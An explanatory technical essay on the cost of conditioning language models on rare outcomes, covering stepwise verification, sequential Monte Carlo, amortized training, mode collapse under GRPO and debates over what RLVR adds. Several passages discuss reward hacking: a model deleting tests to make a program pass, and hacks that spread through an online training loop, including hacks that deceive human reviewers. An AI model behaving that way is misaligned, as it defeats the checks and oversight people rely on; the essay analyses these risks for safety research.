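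*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for text. The base model writes D random bits, and each bit determines whether one weight from a list is included. The goal is to make the included weights add up to a given total. Checking a solution takes one sum, but finding one is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

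Similar results are much older. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks, a standard kind of probabilistic model, is NP-hard. Complexity theory also has a version of the Outcome Pump, called *postselection*, in which we suppose that only the runs of a randomized computation with a chosen result happened, without having to sample until one occurs. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that a quantum computer with postselection could solve every problem in a class called PP, which includes all the problems whose solutions are quick to check, though nobody expects a physical machine to do this.

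Botta and colleagues give another construction that is hard even with unlimited computing power, if the model can be accessed only through its samples. The model writes D − 1 random bits, then a last bit that makes the number of 1s odd. If the first D − 1 bits match one secret string, the last bit makes the number even instead. The goal is an output with an even number of 1s, which only the secret string leads to. Trying any other string only rules that string out, so finding the secret takes on the order of 2^(D−1) calls to the model. With D = 41, this is a 40-bit goal that takes on the order of 2^40 calls to reach.

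In the hash and secret-opening examples, and in the original form of the lock example, an almost correct answer looks no better than a wrong one. For instance, a key with 255 of its 256 bits correct has a completely different hash.

### Paying for one step at a time

Now suppose a 40-bit goal consists of eight steps, each of which the base model gets right 1 time in 32, and a checker can verify each step before the next begins. The sampler draws the first step until it passes, keeps it, and moves on to the second. Each step takes 32 draws on average, so the whole goal takes 256 instead of 1.1 trillion. Each draw is also shorter, because it covers only one step.

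In general, a goal of k bits in m equal steps takes m × 2^(k/m) draws. For 40 bits:

| Steps | Bits per step | Average draws in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.1 trillion |
| 2 | 20 | 2.1 million |
| 4 | 10 | 4,096 |
| 8 | 5 | 256 |
| 40 | 1 | 80 |

Most of the reduction in draws comes from the first few divisions. If the steps are unequal, the hardest one takes most of the draws. A 20-bit step followed by twenty 1-bit steps still takes about a million draws, nearly all of them on the first step.

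Selecting step by step works only if the checker can recognize partial success, which a hash prevents. Outputs that pass one step must also be able to pass the later ones. The first half of a proof can be correct and still lead nowhere, and a story can begin well in a way that rules out the intended ending. Suppose half of what passes each of the first seven steps is a dead end, and the checker can't detect this until the output is finished. Only 1 complete attempt in 128 then succeeds, so reaching the goal takes about 33,000 draws instead of 256. This is still far below a trillion, but each further bit of information the checker misses doubles the number of draws.

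Botta and colleagues analyze the ideal case, in which the checker is always right about whether a partial output can still be completed successfully. For a goal that allows only one string of D bits, drawing whole strings takes D × 2^D calls to the model on average, while checking each bit takes 2D. For a lock with ten switches that click when set correctly, that means setting a switch 20 times instead of 10,240. They also trained a checker to help a code-writing model produce test cases for Python functions. A sampler that could erase its last few tokens when the checker rejected a partial output was more efficient and accurate than simpler kinds of rejection sampling, and its outputs were more varied.

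Checking step by step can distort the result, though. Suppose a model flips three fair coins, and the goal is at least one tail. The checker rejects nothing before the last flip, because a tail might still come. If the first two flips are heads, the sampler repeats the third until it lands tails. Heads-heads-tails therefore comes up 1 time in 4 and each of the other six valid sequences 1 time in 8, whereas the conditioned model gives all seven the same probability. The sampler always reaches the goal but doesn't preserve the base model's relative odds, and preserving them was one of the main attractions of conditioning.

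### Looking ahead

To produce outputs with the correct probabilities, the sampler needs the value function, which gives each partial output's chance of success, not just whether success is still possible. In the coin example, using the value function would make the sampler choose tails slightly more often on the first flip.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of sampling from a target distribution. Rejecting whole outputs takes time proportional to the largest ratio of an output's probability under the target to its probability under the base model. Sampling one step at a time with a perfect value function takes time roughly proportional to the number of steps times the largest such ratio for a single step. If every token in a text of H tokens has to become twice as likely, the first method takes time proportional to 2^H and the second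 to about 2H.

But exact value functions are usually too hard to compute. An exact value function for the hash would reveal the key bit by bit, so computing it must be as hard as reversing the hash. Looking ahead is useful when someone can estimate the chance of success from a partial output, but these estimates contain errors that may build up.

Rohatgi and colleagues show how small errors in a value estimate grow with the length of the text. Their base model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and the goal is a text without any c. The correct conditioned model writes a and b equally often. If the value estimate is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a, the sampler writes a about 52.4% of the time. In a text of 400 letters this adds about 10 extra a's, which is hard to notice because the number varies by about that much by chance. In a text of 10,000 letters it adds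 about 240, nearly five times the chance variation, so the distribution of the sampler's texts barely overlaps with the correct one. The texts still meet the goal, since none of them contains a c.

Their remedy is an algorithm that sometimes backtracks. At each step in the tree of partial outputs, it adds or erases a piece, with probabilities based on the value estimates and the base model. If it runs long enough, the finished outputs have the right distribution even when the estimates for partial outputs are wrong, provided that the final check is accurate. In tests on balanced brackets and Python test cases, it reproduced the target distribution better than simpler samplers did.

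*Sequential Monte Carlo* deals with uncertainty by following many partial outputs at once. The sampler starts, say, a hundred texts and adds a token to each. It weights each text by how much the new token raised the estimated chance of success, then draws a new set of a hundred in proportion to those weights, so promising texts tend to be copied and poor ones dropped. It repeats these steps until the texts are complete, dropping failures early instead of finishing them.

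In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to supply the estimates, which they call twist functions. In one test, a small story-writing model had to produce stories that a classifier rated as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of stories to find one, so this is an event of roughly 18 bits. Importance sampling from the base model generally found none. Sequential Monte Carlo with learned estimates got close to the true conditioned distribution when it followed enough stories at once. It needed orders of magnitude fewer stories when the estimates also guided the choice of each token.

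This comparison leaves out the samples used to train the networks. The estimates also worked much better for some goals than for others. On a graded version of the toxicity task, the best guided samplers came within about 1 nat of the target when producing one text at a time. Zhao and colleagues also tried *infilling*, where the model writes fifteen tokens that have to lead naturally into a given ending of ten tokens. On that task, the best sampler was 13 nats from the target on average. One network had to handle every possible ending, which may explain part of the gap. Another possible reason is that toxicity shows early in a story, while it is hard to tell from the first few tokens of a passage whether it will fit a particular ending.

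*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) measures the error in the estimates by comparing each one with the average of the estimates one step later, which it should match. If the mismatch is at most about 1/T for an output of T steps, the computation needed for sequential Monte Carlo grows only as a power of T. Without any guidance, the computation needed can be exponential in T. The acceptable error depends on T because errors compound across steps. Over 100 steps, errors of 1% compound to a factor of at most about 2.7, but errors of 10% can compound to a factor of nearly 14,000.

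Zhu and Lu also assume that the estimate never changes by more than a factor of L in a single step, and their bound for the basic algorithm grows with the sixth power of L. This assumption makes the idea of partial credit precise. If the estimate for the hash stays flat until the key is finished, it has to jump by an enormous factor at the end, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

Similar gains are possible in training. Foster and colleagues show that an algorithm that explores token by token can replace coverage over whole outputs with coverage over single tokens, which again can mean a factor of 2 instead of 2^H. The algorithm must be able to restart from any partial text, and in the desired model, a simple function of known features must capture everything that matters about the future at each token. The result depends mostly on this assumption about the model, and they present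 it as a proof of concept. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) gives a negative result for methods that make a model's most probable outputs even more probable. Token-level adjustments that take little compute can't reproduce the effect of these methods without information about how the text might continue.

### Drawing from somewhere else

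Structure can also help when there are no intermediate steps to check. The chance of at least 90 heads in 100 fair tosses is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, or 56 bits, so rejection sampling would need about 65 million billion sets of tosses on average. With a biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time, more than half of the sets have at least 90 heads, but very high counts turn up more often among them than they would with a fair coin. Accepting every set with exactly 90 heads, one in 9 of those with 91, one in 81 of those with 92, and so on corrects for this and gives an exact sample from the fair coin conditioned on at least 90 heads. Each accepted sample takes about seven sets on average.

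The event is as improbable as before, but it is easy to sample because each extra head brings the goal closer by the same amount, so we know how to bias the coin. Conditioning 56 fair tosses on one secret sequence, which a checker confirms only when it is complete, would take tens of quadrillions of tries, even though that event is almost exactly as improbable.

In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) estimate much smaller probabilities. They simulate a point moved by random noise in two dimensions and estimate how often it ends up past a certain line. At the lowest noise level they test, the probability is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰³, or 672 bits. Their method first uses gradients to find the most likely way for the noise to cause the event. It then draws samples near that route, accounting for how the boundary of the event curves around it. With the older method, which only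 shifts the noise towards the route, the number of samples needed grows slowly as the event gets rarer. With the correction for curvature, that number stays bounded however rare the event becomes.

The method requires a smooth boundary, usable gradients, and a single route that is clearly more likely than all others. Li and colleagues warn that the last condition is hard to verify in high dimensions, and that when it fails, the older approach can be worse than sampling blindly. Few goals for a piece of text meet these conditions. Still, a 672-bit event can be sampled with little computation, while a 40-bit hash puzzle takes a trillion tries, so there is no fixed relationship between bits and computing power. The computation needed depends on whether the goal gives partial credit that the sampler can detect and use.

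### The same bits for less money

If the steps are independent, the eight-step search returns the same conditioned model as a trillion blind draws, and that model is still 40 bits from the base model.

A limit on the number of draws therefore gives less protection when the draws are split across steps. Choosing the best of 256 whole outputs can make an output at most 256 times as likely, while splitting the same 256 draws across eight steps can make it 2⁴⁰ times as likely. Suppose the base model produces a disastrous output once in 100 trillion outputs, and that output would pass all eight checks. Best-of-256 returns it at most about once in 400 billion uses, while the eight-step search returns it about 1% of the time. Beirami and colleagues mention a practical intermediate method that applies best-of-N to successive blocks of text and reaches similar trade-offs between reward and divergence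 with about a tenth as many draws.

The exponential growth in the number of samples needed works as a safety limit only for goals that give no partial credit. For goals that do, anyone who wants to keep conditioning mild has to limit the bits directly, because limiting the number of samples isn't enough. Developers also have good reasons to look for partial credit, since a checker that can grade half-finished work makes a model more useful right away.

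## Training a model to give conditioned outputs directly

Partial credit can reduce the number of draws needed for a 40-bit output from a trillion to a few hundred, but a sampler has to repeat the process for every new answer. Developers who need many answers usually train the model to give good outputs directly. This amortization saves computation but also changes the result, because a network trained on a limited set of samples has to generalize to cases the samples don't cover.

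### Searching afresh and learning from solutions

Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* contrasts direct optimization, which searches afresh for each new problem, with amortized optimization, which learns to map problems straight to solutions. A chess program that searches a tree of possible moves can play arbitrarily well given the rules and enough computing power, while a network that maps positions straight to moves has to learn from millions of games.

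With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the best solution, while an amortized optimizer finds the best prediction of a solution based on the solutions in its data. Many systems combine the two. AlphaGo, for example, used a trained network to suggest promising moves and a tree search to choose among them.

Millidge expects amortized systems to be safer than direct optimizers. A direct optimizer's behaviour can depart from its past behaviour without limit, but an amortized system is limited by how well it generalizes, and he thinks networks almost certainly can't generalize arbitrarily far from their training data. More computing power would mostly make an amortized system match its data better, which would make it safer if the data gave dangerous behaviour very little weight.

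Part of this picture is out of date. In 2022 he thought it would be hard for a network to run a powerful search internally, because it computes each token in a fixed number of steps and can't loop or branch, though he noted that a language model gains a basic ability to plan when it writes out its reasoning. Developers have since trained models with reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning, in which they can try an approach, find a mistake and start again before answering. These models learn by amortization and then search directly, so they depend much less on a single learned guess.

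Search can also help a network with problems unlike those it trained on. In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) describe networks that learn to score one constraint at a time, such as whether a row of a chessboard holds exactly one queen. For a new puzzle, a program adds up the scores for all its constraints and searches for an arrangement that satisfies them. On most of the puzzles tested, including some larger than any in training, this method did better than networks that had learned to map whole puzzles to solutions.

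### Two directions of fit

The simplest way to amortize conditioning is to collect successes and imitate them. Developers draw outputs from the base model, discard those that fail the verifier, and train the model to predict the rest. The outputs that pass are exact samples from the conditioned model. As Dai and Du show, making them as probable as possible under the new model Q is the same as minimizing the *forward KL*:

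KL(P(· | E) ‖ Q)

KL-regularized reinforcement learning instead minimizes the *reverse KL*, KL(Q ‖ P_β), where P_β is the tilted distribution. The reverse KL averages over Q's own outputs, while the forward KL averages over the conditioned model's outputs. Minimizing either would make Q equal its target if Q could match it exactly, but when it can't, the two directions penalize different mistakes.

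Suppose the conditioned model gives outputs A and B half the time each. A model that always gives A has a reverse KL of 1 bit from the conditioned model, but its forward KL is infinite because it never gives B. A model that gives A a quarter of the time, B a quarter of the time and failures the other half has a forward KL of 1 bit and an infinite reverse KL. Forward KL training therefore spreads probability over every success found, even if some of it ends up on failures, while reverse KL training avoids failures but may drop some successes.

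Imitating successes also favours easy problems. If developers draw the same number of outputs for every prompt and pool the ones that pass, a prompt the base model solves half the time contributes 500 times as many examples as one it solves once in 1,000 attempts. Prompts with no successes contribute no examples.

Tomihari and Sato tested how much of a slow sampler's benefit a model can gain through training. Their target distribution raises the probability of each whole output to the fourth power and rescales, which further favours likely outputs. This is the tilted distribution when the reward is the model's own log-probability. They ran the slow sampler for this target on 500 maths problems, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the results by forward KL. On other problems, the base model answered 51% correctly with ordinary sampling and 71% with the slow sampler. The trained model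 answered 64% correctly with ordinary sampling. Sharpening the probabilities at each token, which takes little extra compute, raised the base model to 68% and the trained model to 72%. A network with random weights got every answer wrong, with or without the slow sampler, so the method depends on a base model that already tends to give correct answers high probability.

Training can also miss its target permanently if the network is too small or settles on a few of the target's peaks. Choi, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling*, contrast this with sampling methods such as sequential Monte Carlo, which approach the target as they use more draws. A trained sampler, though, is fast and can exploit regularities in the target. The paper's method uses the trained sampler to guide sequential Monte Carlo, then trains it on the resulting samples.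 On targets with several separate peaks, including the possible shapes of a small molecule, this came closer to the target than earlier methods of either kind.

### Selecting and retraining in a loop

A developer can select again after training. Suppose we draw outputs from the base model, keep the best 1/32, train a new model on them, and repeat with the new model. If training is perfect, the first round gives the base model conditioned on the best 1/32 of its outputs. Conditioning preserves the relative odds of the outputs that remain, so the best 1/32 of the new model's outputs are the best 1/1,024 of the base model's. After r rounds, we have the base model conditioned on the best 32⁻ʳ of its outputs, which is 5r bits of optimization.

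Each round takes 32 draws per kept output. If we keep 10,000 outputs each time, four rounds take 1.28 million draws and apply 20 bits. Rejection sampling would take about 10 billion draws to get as many outputs of that quality. Eight rounds take 2.56 million draws and apply 40 bits, after which the trained model produces each 40-bit output in a single draw.

Versions of this loop are in use. Dai and Du describe iterative BOND, which trains a model to imitate the best of N of its own outputs, then repeats this with the improved model. The *cross-entropy method*, a planning technique, draws action sequences from a bell curve, refits the curve to the highest-scoring sequences, and draws again.

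The optimization comes from selecting outputs. A commenter on *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* pointed out that a model trained on its own unselected outputs doesn't change on average, because the updates cancel out. The loop also needs a graded score. If the goal is to open a 40-bit lock and the score shows only whether it opened, the first 320,000 draws would almost certainly all fail, leaving nothing to select. Foster and colleagues' lower bound covers goals of this kind, so retraining doesn't avoid the bound.

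But the loop can reach 40 bits only if the network generalizes from the outputs we keep to better ones that nobody has sampled. The best of 320,000 draws is typically about an 18-bit output. A network that only memorized the 10,000 outputs we kept would repeat them in the next round. We would then keep about 312 of them, then about 10, then the single best one, after which the network could not improve.

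How far the model moves from the base model depends on what it learns from the selected outputs. Suppose each output is a number, which is also its score, and the base model's outputs follow a bell curve. The table shows the average score after each round, in standard deviations above the base model's mean, for several ways of learning from the selected outputs.

| Rounds | Bits of selection | Perfect conditioning | Memorizes the kept outputs | Refits a bell curve | Moves the bell curve without narrowing it |
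|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 20 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 9.0 |
| 8 | 40 | 7.2 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

The refitted bell curve narrows so quickly that the loop stalls below the best output in the original sample. The curve that never narrows overshoots, and after four rounds and only 20 bits of selection, the base model would have a probability of about 2⁻⁶³ of producing an output at least as good as that curve's average. A real network won't follow either pattern exactly, but the table shows that the total bits of selection don't measure how far a trained model has moved.

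The calculation also assumes that the model controls everything the score depends on. Dai and Du note that when outcomes are partly random, conditioning on a high score favours actions that were followed by good luck. As with the lottery ticket, retraining on those actions won't reproduce the luck.

This loop also weakens the hope that amortized systems stay close to their past behaviour. A commenter on Millidge's post argued that in reinforcement learning, extra computing power mostly goes into gathering more experience, so the dataset isn't fixed. If exploration reaches the unwanted solutions that a direct optimizer would find, they enter the data, and the trained model learns to produce them.

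### Unfamiliar requests and unfamiliar behaviour

"Off-distribution" can refer to what a model is asked or to what it does. A request for a poem about a newly discovered species is unlike anything in the training data, but the model may respond with an ordinary poem. A model that deletes the tests when asked to fix a failing program is doing something the base model might almost never do, even though the request is familiar.

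KL divergence from the base model measures how unusual the trained model's behaviour is, but only on the prompts used to calculate it. It doesn't show how the trained model will answer other prompts, or whether the base model would have handled them well. Millidge's worry about generalization mainly concerns unfamiliar requests.

Rejection sampling only selects among the base model's outputs, so it doesn't change how the model answers other prompts. Training changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so rewarding certain behaviour on one set of tasks can also change its behaviour on tasks that nobody trained it on or checked.

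For agents, unusual behaviour also leads to unfamiliar situations, because each action affects what the agent sees next. For example, an imitator that strays too close to a vase has few recordings to guide it. Selecting whole attempts by their final score helps only if the model has already been in that situation often enough for good and bad responses to affect the scores.

### Why training settles on a few successes

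Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward and a very small KL penalty should, in theory, give the conditioned model. In practice, models trained this way often produce a much narrower range of successes. Dymetman explains this by comparing how the objective J ranks two imperfect models, Q′ and Q:

J(Q′) − J(Q) = (success rate of Q′ − success rate of Q) − β × [KL(Q′ ‖ P) − KL(Q ‖ P)]

As β shrinks, the difference in success rates dominates. In his example with five outputs, one model succeeds 93% of the time and gives the three valid outputs in exactly the right proportions. A second model succeeds 98% of the time but gives the same output 88% of the time. The second model is 0.78 nats further from the base model than the first, so by this formula it scores higher once β falls below about 0.064.

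The conditioned model would beat both, but a network may not be able to represent it. A network can give one valid text every time by memorizing a single path through the tokens, but it must coordinate its choices across every path, in the right proportions, to match the conditioned model. Dymetman argues that a small β therefore pushes training towards the narrow models it can reach, though he presents this as a qualitative prediction rather than a theorem.

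He demonstrates it with a toy model that generates three tokens from an alphabet of three. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, which happens about 35% of the time in the base model. The trained model chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it can't compare the third token with the first. At β = 0.2, training puts 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on just one of them. The conditioned model would give about 49% of its probability to the six valid sequences with a different middle token, which have little probability after training.

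Forward KL training avoids this collapse. The best model of the same type by forward KL stays much closer to the conditioned model, but only 39% of its outputs are valid, hardly more than for the base model. Kruszewski and colleagues, whose experiments Dymetman cites, tried objectives between forward and reverse KL and found a similar trade-off. The objectives nearer to forward KL gave more varied successful outputs.

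A model that can represent the conditioned model may still not learn it. When Dymetman let the toy model see both previous tokens, training with a small β still collapsed it to a single sequence, because the early push towards validity was so strong. Starting from a model trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

Collapse also removes some of the safety properties of conditioning. A model that always gives the same valid output multiplies that output's probability by more than the goal requires, as in the example of the lock that four combinations could open. For long texts the factor can be extremely large, because any particular text is very improbable to begin with. Taylor's bound on harm relies on a cap on this factor, so it doesn't apply to a collapsed model, even one trained for a goal that requires only a few bits of optimization.

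### How small samples lose rare successes

Collapse can also start with the samples. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, draws a group of outputs for each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. If all the outputs pass or all fail, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often the model learns from a group that contains no example of a particular rare kind of success. If the model succeeds with probability μ, and the rare kind has probability τ, this happens with probability

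(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

The first term is the chance that the group contains no rare success. The other two subtract the cases where all the outputs are common successes or all are failures. For a model that succeeds half the time, with a rare method that accounts for 1% of its outputs, the probability of an update without a rare success is 49% for groups of 2, 92% for groups of 8, 72% for groups of 32 and 28% for groups of 128. It is highest for groups of intermediate size because very small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually include a rare success.

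An update of this kind can make rare successes even rarer. It raises the probability of the successes in the group, and because probabilities must sum to one, other outputs lose probability. Plyusov and colleagues show that successes outside the group can become less likely even while the overall success rate rises. In a simulation with 128,000 possible outputs, 10,000 of them correct, the total probability of a correct output grew for every group size, but at intermediate sizes most of the originally correct outputs lost probability.

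They saw a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained on maths problems.

| Training method | Group size | Problems solved on one attempt | Problems solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

Their modification, F-GRPO, reduces the size of an update when most of the group has already succeeded. With groups of 8, it recovered about as much variety as groups of 32 while using a quarter of the samples. The results for groups of 2 are harder to interpret, because the model may have kept its variety by changing less. The loss of variety also spread to tasks that weren't part of the training. On tests of logic, science and following instructions, the model solved 67.3% of problems at least once in 256 attempts when trained with groups of 2, and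 55.9% when trained with groups of 8.

Losing alternative solutions can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, each maze had only one correct route for the model to find. With ordinary GRPO, a single attempt solved between 66% and 76% of the mazes, depending on the group size, and 256 attempts solved only 67% to 77%. The model had become so predictable that if it failed a maze once, it nearly always failed it again.

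### Marks's online loop

Marks hoped that a gentler training loop could improve on human performance without losing the safety of imitation. In the method he calls online generative modelling, an agent first learns from recordings of people, then acts on its own, and its attempts are added to the training data. His preferred target, the 95th percentile of past scores, therefore rises as the agent improves.

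Marks expects new behaviour to appear slowly, and gives the example of an agent that stores its last 10,000 attempts and finds a reward hack by chance. Only one of the 500 attempts in the top 5% of its memory is a hack. A model that always hacked would predict the other 499 very badly, so training should make hacking only slightly more common. People could then notice the first cases and give negative feedback before the behaviour began to look normal.

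Reviewers have some time to catch a hack before it spreads to every attempt, but not much. Suppose the agent imitates its top 5% of attempts exactly, every hack scores in that group, and each new batch of 10,000 attempts replaces the whole memory. The number of hacks then goes from 1 to 20 to 400 to 8,000, and in the fifth batch every attempt is a hack. Reviewers who check 100 random attempts per batch have about an 18% chance of seeing a hack in the second batch and a 98% chance in the third. They would probably catch it in time if they recognized it, but they are least likely to recognize a hack that involves deceiving them.

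His suggested safeguards include taking the score from a reward model that people keep correcting while the agent trains, tuning how quickly behaviour changes, and keeping half of the data from the original human recordings. Keeping those recordings protects less if the agent imitates the top 5% of all the data, because that group may contain no human attempts once the agent outscores people. With 5,000 human recordings and 5,000 recent attempts in memory, the hacks still increase tenfold with each batch, and the fifth batch is again all hacks. Human recordings would restrain the agent more if they made up half of the high-scoring group it imitates.

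A commenter thought the behaviour could change much more suddenly. A mouse with a mental map of a maze can go straight to a new food location after finding it once, and a large model that understands its environment might need only one example of a hack. It might even learn of one from something people tell it. The commenter also argued that a single enormous score would change the model's idea of what a 95th-percentile score is. Marks replied that the training program calculates the target from stored scores, so the agent doesn't choose it. The model learns to act as in past attempts that reached the target, which isn't the same as learning to maximize the score.

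The reply answers the point about the target but only partly answers the point about learning from one example. Marks's argument applies to a model that fits its stored attempts accurately, but a network may generalize from a single hack to many situations not covered by its memory. He proposed testing this in simple simulated worlds, including one where an agent that should water tomatoes can score points by putting a bucket on its head, and in a video game with a known bug that gives unlimited points. The tests would mainly measure whether the agent uses these exploits occasionally at first, which would give people time to intervene, or switches to them almost at once.

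## Whether training reaches results the base model could not be sampled for

A retraining loop depends on the network generalizing to outputs that nobody has sampled, and researchers disagree about how often language models do this. Some hold that reinforcement learning only makes likely what the base model could already produce, and others that it extends what the model can do. Most of the evidence comes from maths and programming problems, where a program can check the answers. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the problem contributes on average

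1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time therefore counts for 0.01 at k = 1 and 0.92 at k = 256.

### Base models that catch up

The best-known evidence that training stays within what the base model can already produce comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program marks each answer right or wrong. The trained models did better on a single attempt. When the models had tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem, and one right answer counted as solving it, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

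The table follows a 7-billion-parameter model through training, tested on competition problems that weren't in its training set.

| Model | Problems solved on one attempt | Problems solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Both columns can be right. Suppose a base model solves half of the problems 10% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 80% but lowers the second to zero. The score on one attempt rises from 5.5% to 40%, while the score over 256 attempts falls from 96% to 50%. Measured losses are much smaller than in this example. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on the same test, the trained models scored between 67.0% and 69.7% over 256 attempts, about level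 with the base model.

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a hard American maths competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

When k is large, a model can reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting a given answer within 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest AIME successes and found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. Programming problems, where a guess almost never passes all the tests, showed the same pattern.

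Another piece of their evidence is weaker. For two AIME problems, they measured the *perplexity* of the trained model's solutions under the base model. Perplexity reflects how improbable a text is per token, on average. The values were in the lower part of the range for the base model's own solutions, which suggests that the base model could easily have written the trained model's solutions. But a few very unlikely tokens barely change the average over a long text. If a 1,000-token solution contains 20 tokens that are each 32 times less likely than usual, the whole text is 100 bits less likely, yet its perplexity is only 7% higher.

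Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the loss at large k to problems that the base model rarely solves. At a 1% success rate, all eight attempts in a training group fail 92% of the time. Training then gives no direct push towards the solution, while updates on other problems keep making the model more predictable. Averaged over three runs, training raised the score on one attempt from 10.2% to 25.1% but lowered the score over 256 attempts from 69.1% to 68.3%. When the model was held close to its base on problems where eight base samples had all failed, the two scores were 29.0% and 73.0%.

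The explanation is plausible and fits the earlier evidence on how training loses diversity. The data are less convincing. Zhou's figures for the base model and the first ordinary training run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, so they may not be an independent replication. The counts of lost problems also conflict: the average is 654 among rarely solved problems but only 201 among all problems.

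Yue and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate solutions by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k they tested, and they don't claim that every kind of training stays within the base model's range. They suggest that reinforcement learning stays closer to the base model because it learns from the model's own attempts, and attempts that differ greatly from the base model's usual output are mostly nonsense and earn no reward.

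### Training that solves new problems

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) was an early counterexample. Liu and colleagues (2025) trained for much longer than usual and, according to Tomihari and Sato, showed that the resulting model can beat the base model across a wide range of k.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) tested ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter models against their base model and found evidence for both positions. One ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model failed to solve in the attempts allowed, 39 of them outside maths. On other tasks the base model caught up when given more attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL solved 28% of questions in one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved only 30% and the base model 40%.

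On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 93.3% of problems within 8,192 attempts, compared with 83.3% for ProRL. This result shows little about reasoning if the grading checks only the final answer, because guessing random whole numbers from 0 to 999 would solve almost every problem in that many tries.

*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer case of extended reach. It reports training a 27-billion-parameter model to write specifications, which state exactly what a program must do. The specifications are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical statements and proofs. With 256 attempts at each of 300 test problems, the model solved 85.7% before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. If the two had been equally capable, each would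 probably have solved about half of those 34 problems by chance.

The trained model also solved more problems in 8 attempts than the starting model did in 256. By that comparison, training helped more than a 32-fold increase in sampling (5 bits) would have.

Wang and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a model they had already trained to imitate about 19,500 examples, many of them written by stronger models. The raw base model solved 14.3% of the problems in four attempts, compared with 40.7% after imitation and 84.3% after reinforcement learning. The comparison at k = 256 therefore shows what reinforcement learning added to a model that had already learned the basics by imitation.

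The reward gave partial credit based on the first check an attempt failed, such as compiling, passing the tests, or doing more than restating the computation. In 37% of the groups of attempts at writing a specification, no attempt passed every check. The model would have learned nothing from those groups under a right-or-wrong reward, but partial credit still separated better attempts from worse ones in about 88% of them. Another 40% of each training batch consisted of failed attempts for the model to repair, together with error messages or a judge's comments, which gave it further information that a right-or-wrong reward leaves out.

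Language models judged part of each specification, so the trained model might have learned to pass their checks without writing correct specifications. Experts confirmed 90 of the 100 accepted specifications they reviewed. The model also improved on a separate benchmark that uses test cases to compare specifications with expert-written ones. Its single-attempt score there rose from 57.3% to 91.9%, which would be hard to explain if it had only learned to pass the judges' checks.

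### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, sharpening it some other way should work about as well. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* with *power sampling*, the slow sampler that Tomihari and Sato later used to produce training data. Power sampling raises the probability of each whole text to the fourth power and needs no training or verifier.

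Sharpening the distribution over whole texts differs from sharpening one token at a time. Suppose a model writes "ab" 40% of the time, "ba" 30% and "bb" 30%. Raising each token's probability to the fourth power makes "b" the first letter 84% of the time, because "b" starts out more likely than "a". Raising each whole text's probability to the fourth power makes "a" the first letter 61% of the time, because "ab" is the most likely text. Karan and Du argue that sharpening over whole texts helps with reasoning, where an attractive early step can lead only to poor continuations.

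Their sampler writes 192 tokens, picks a random position, and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps either the old version or the new one, using a rule that favours text with a higher probability under the base model. After ten rewrites it moves on to the next 192 tokens. With enough rewrites it would sample exactly from the sharpened distribution. In their experiments it generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

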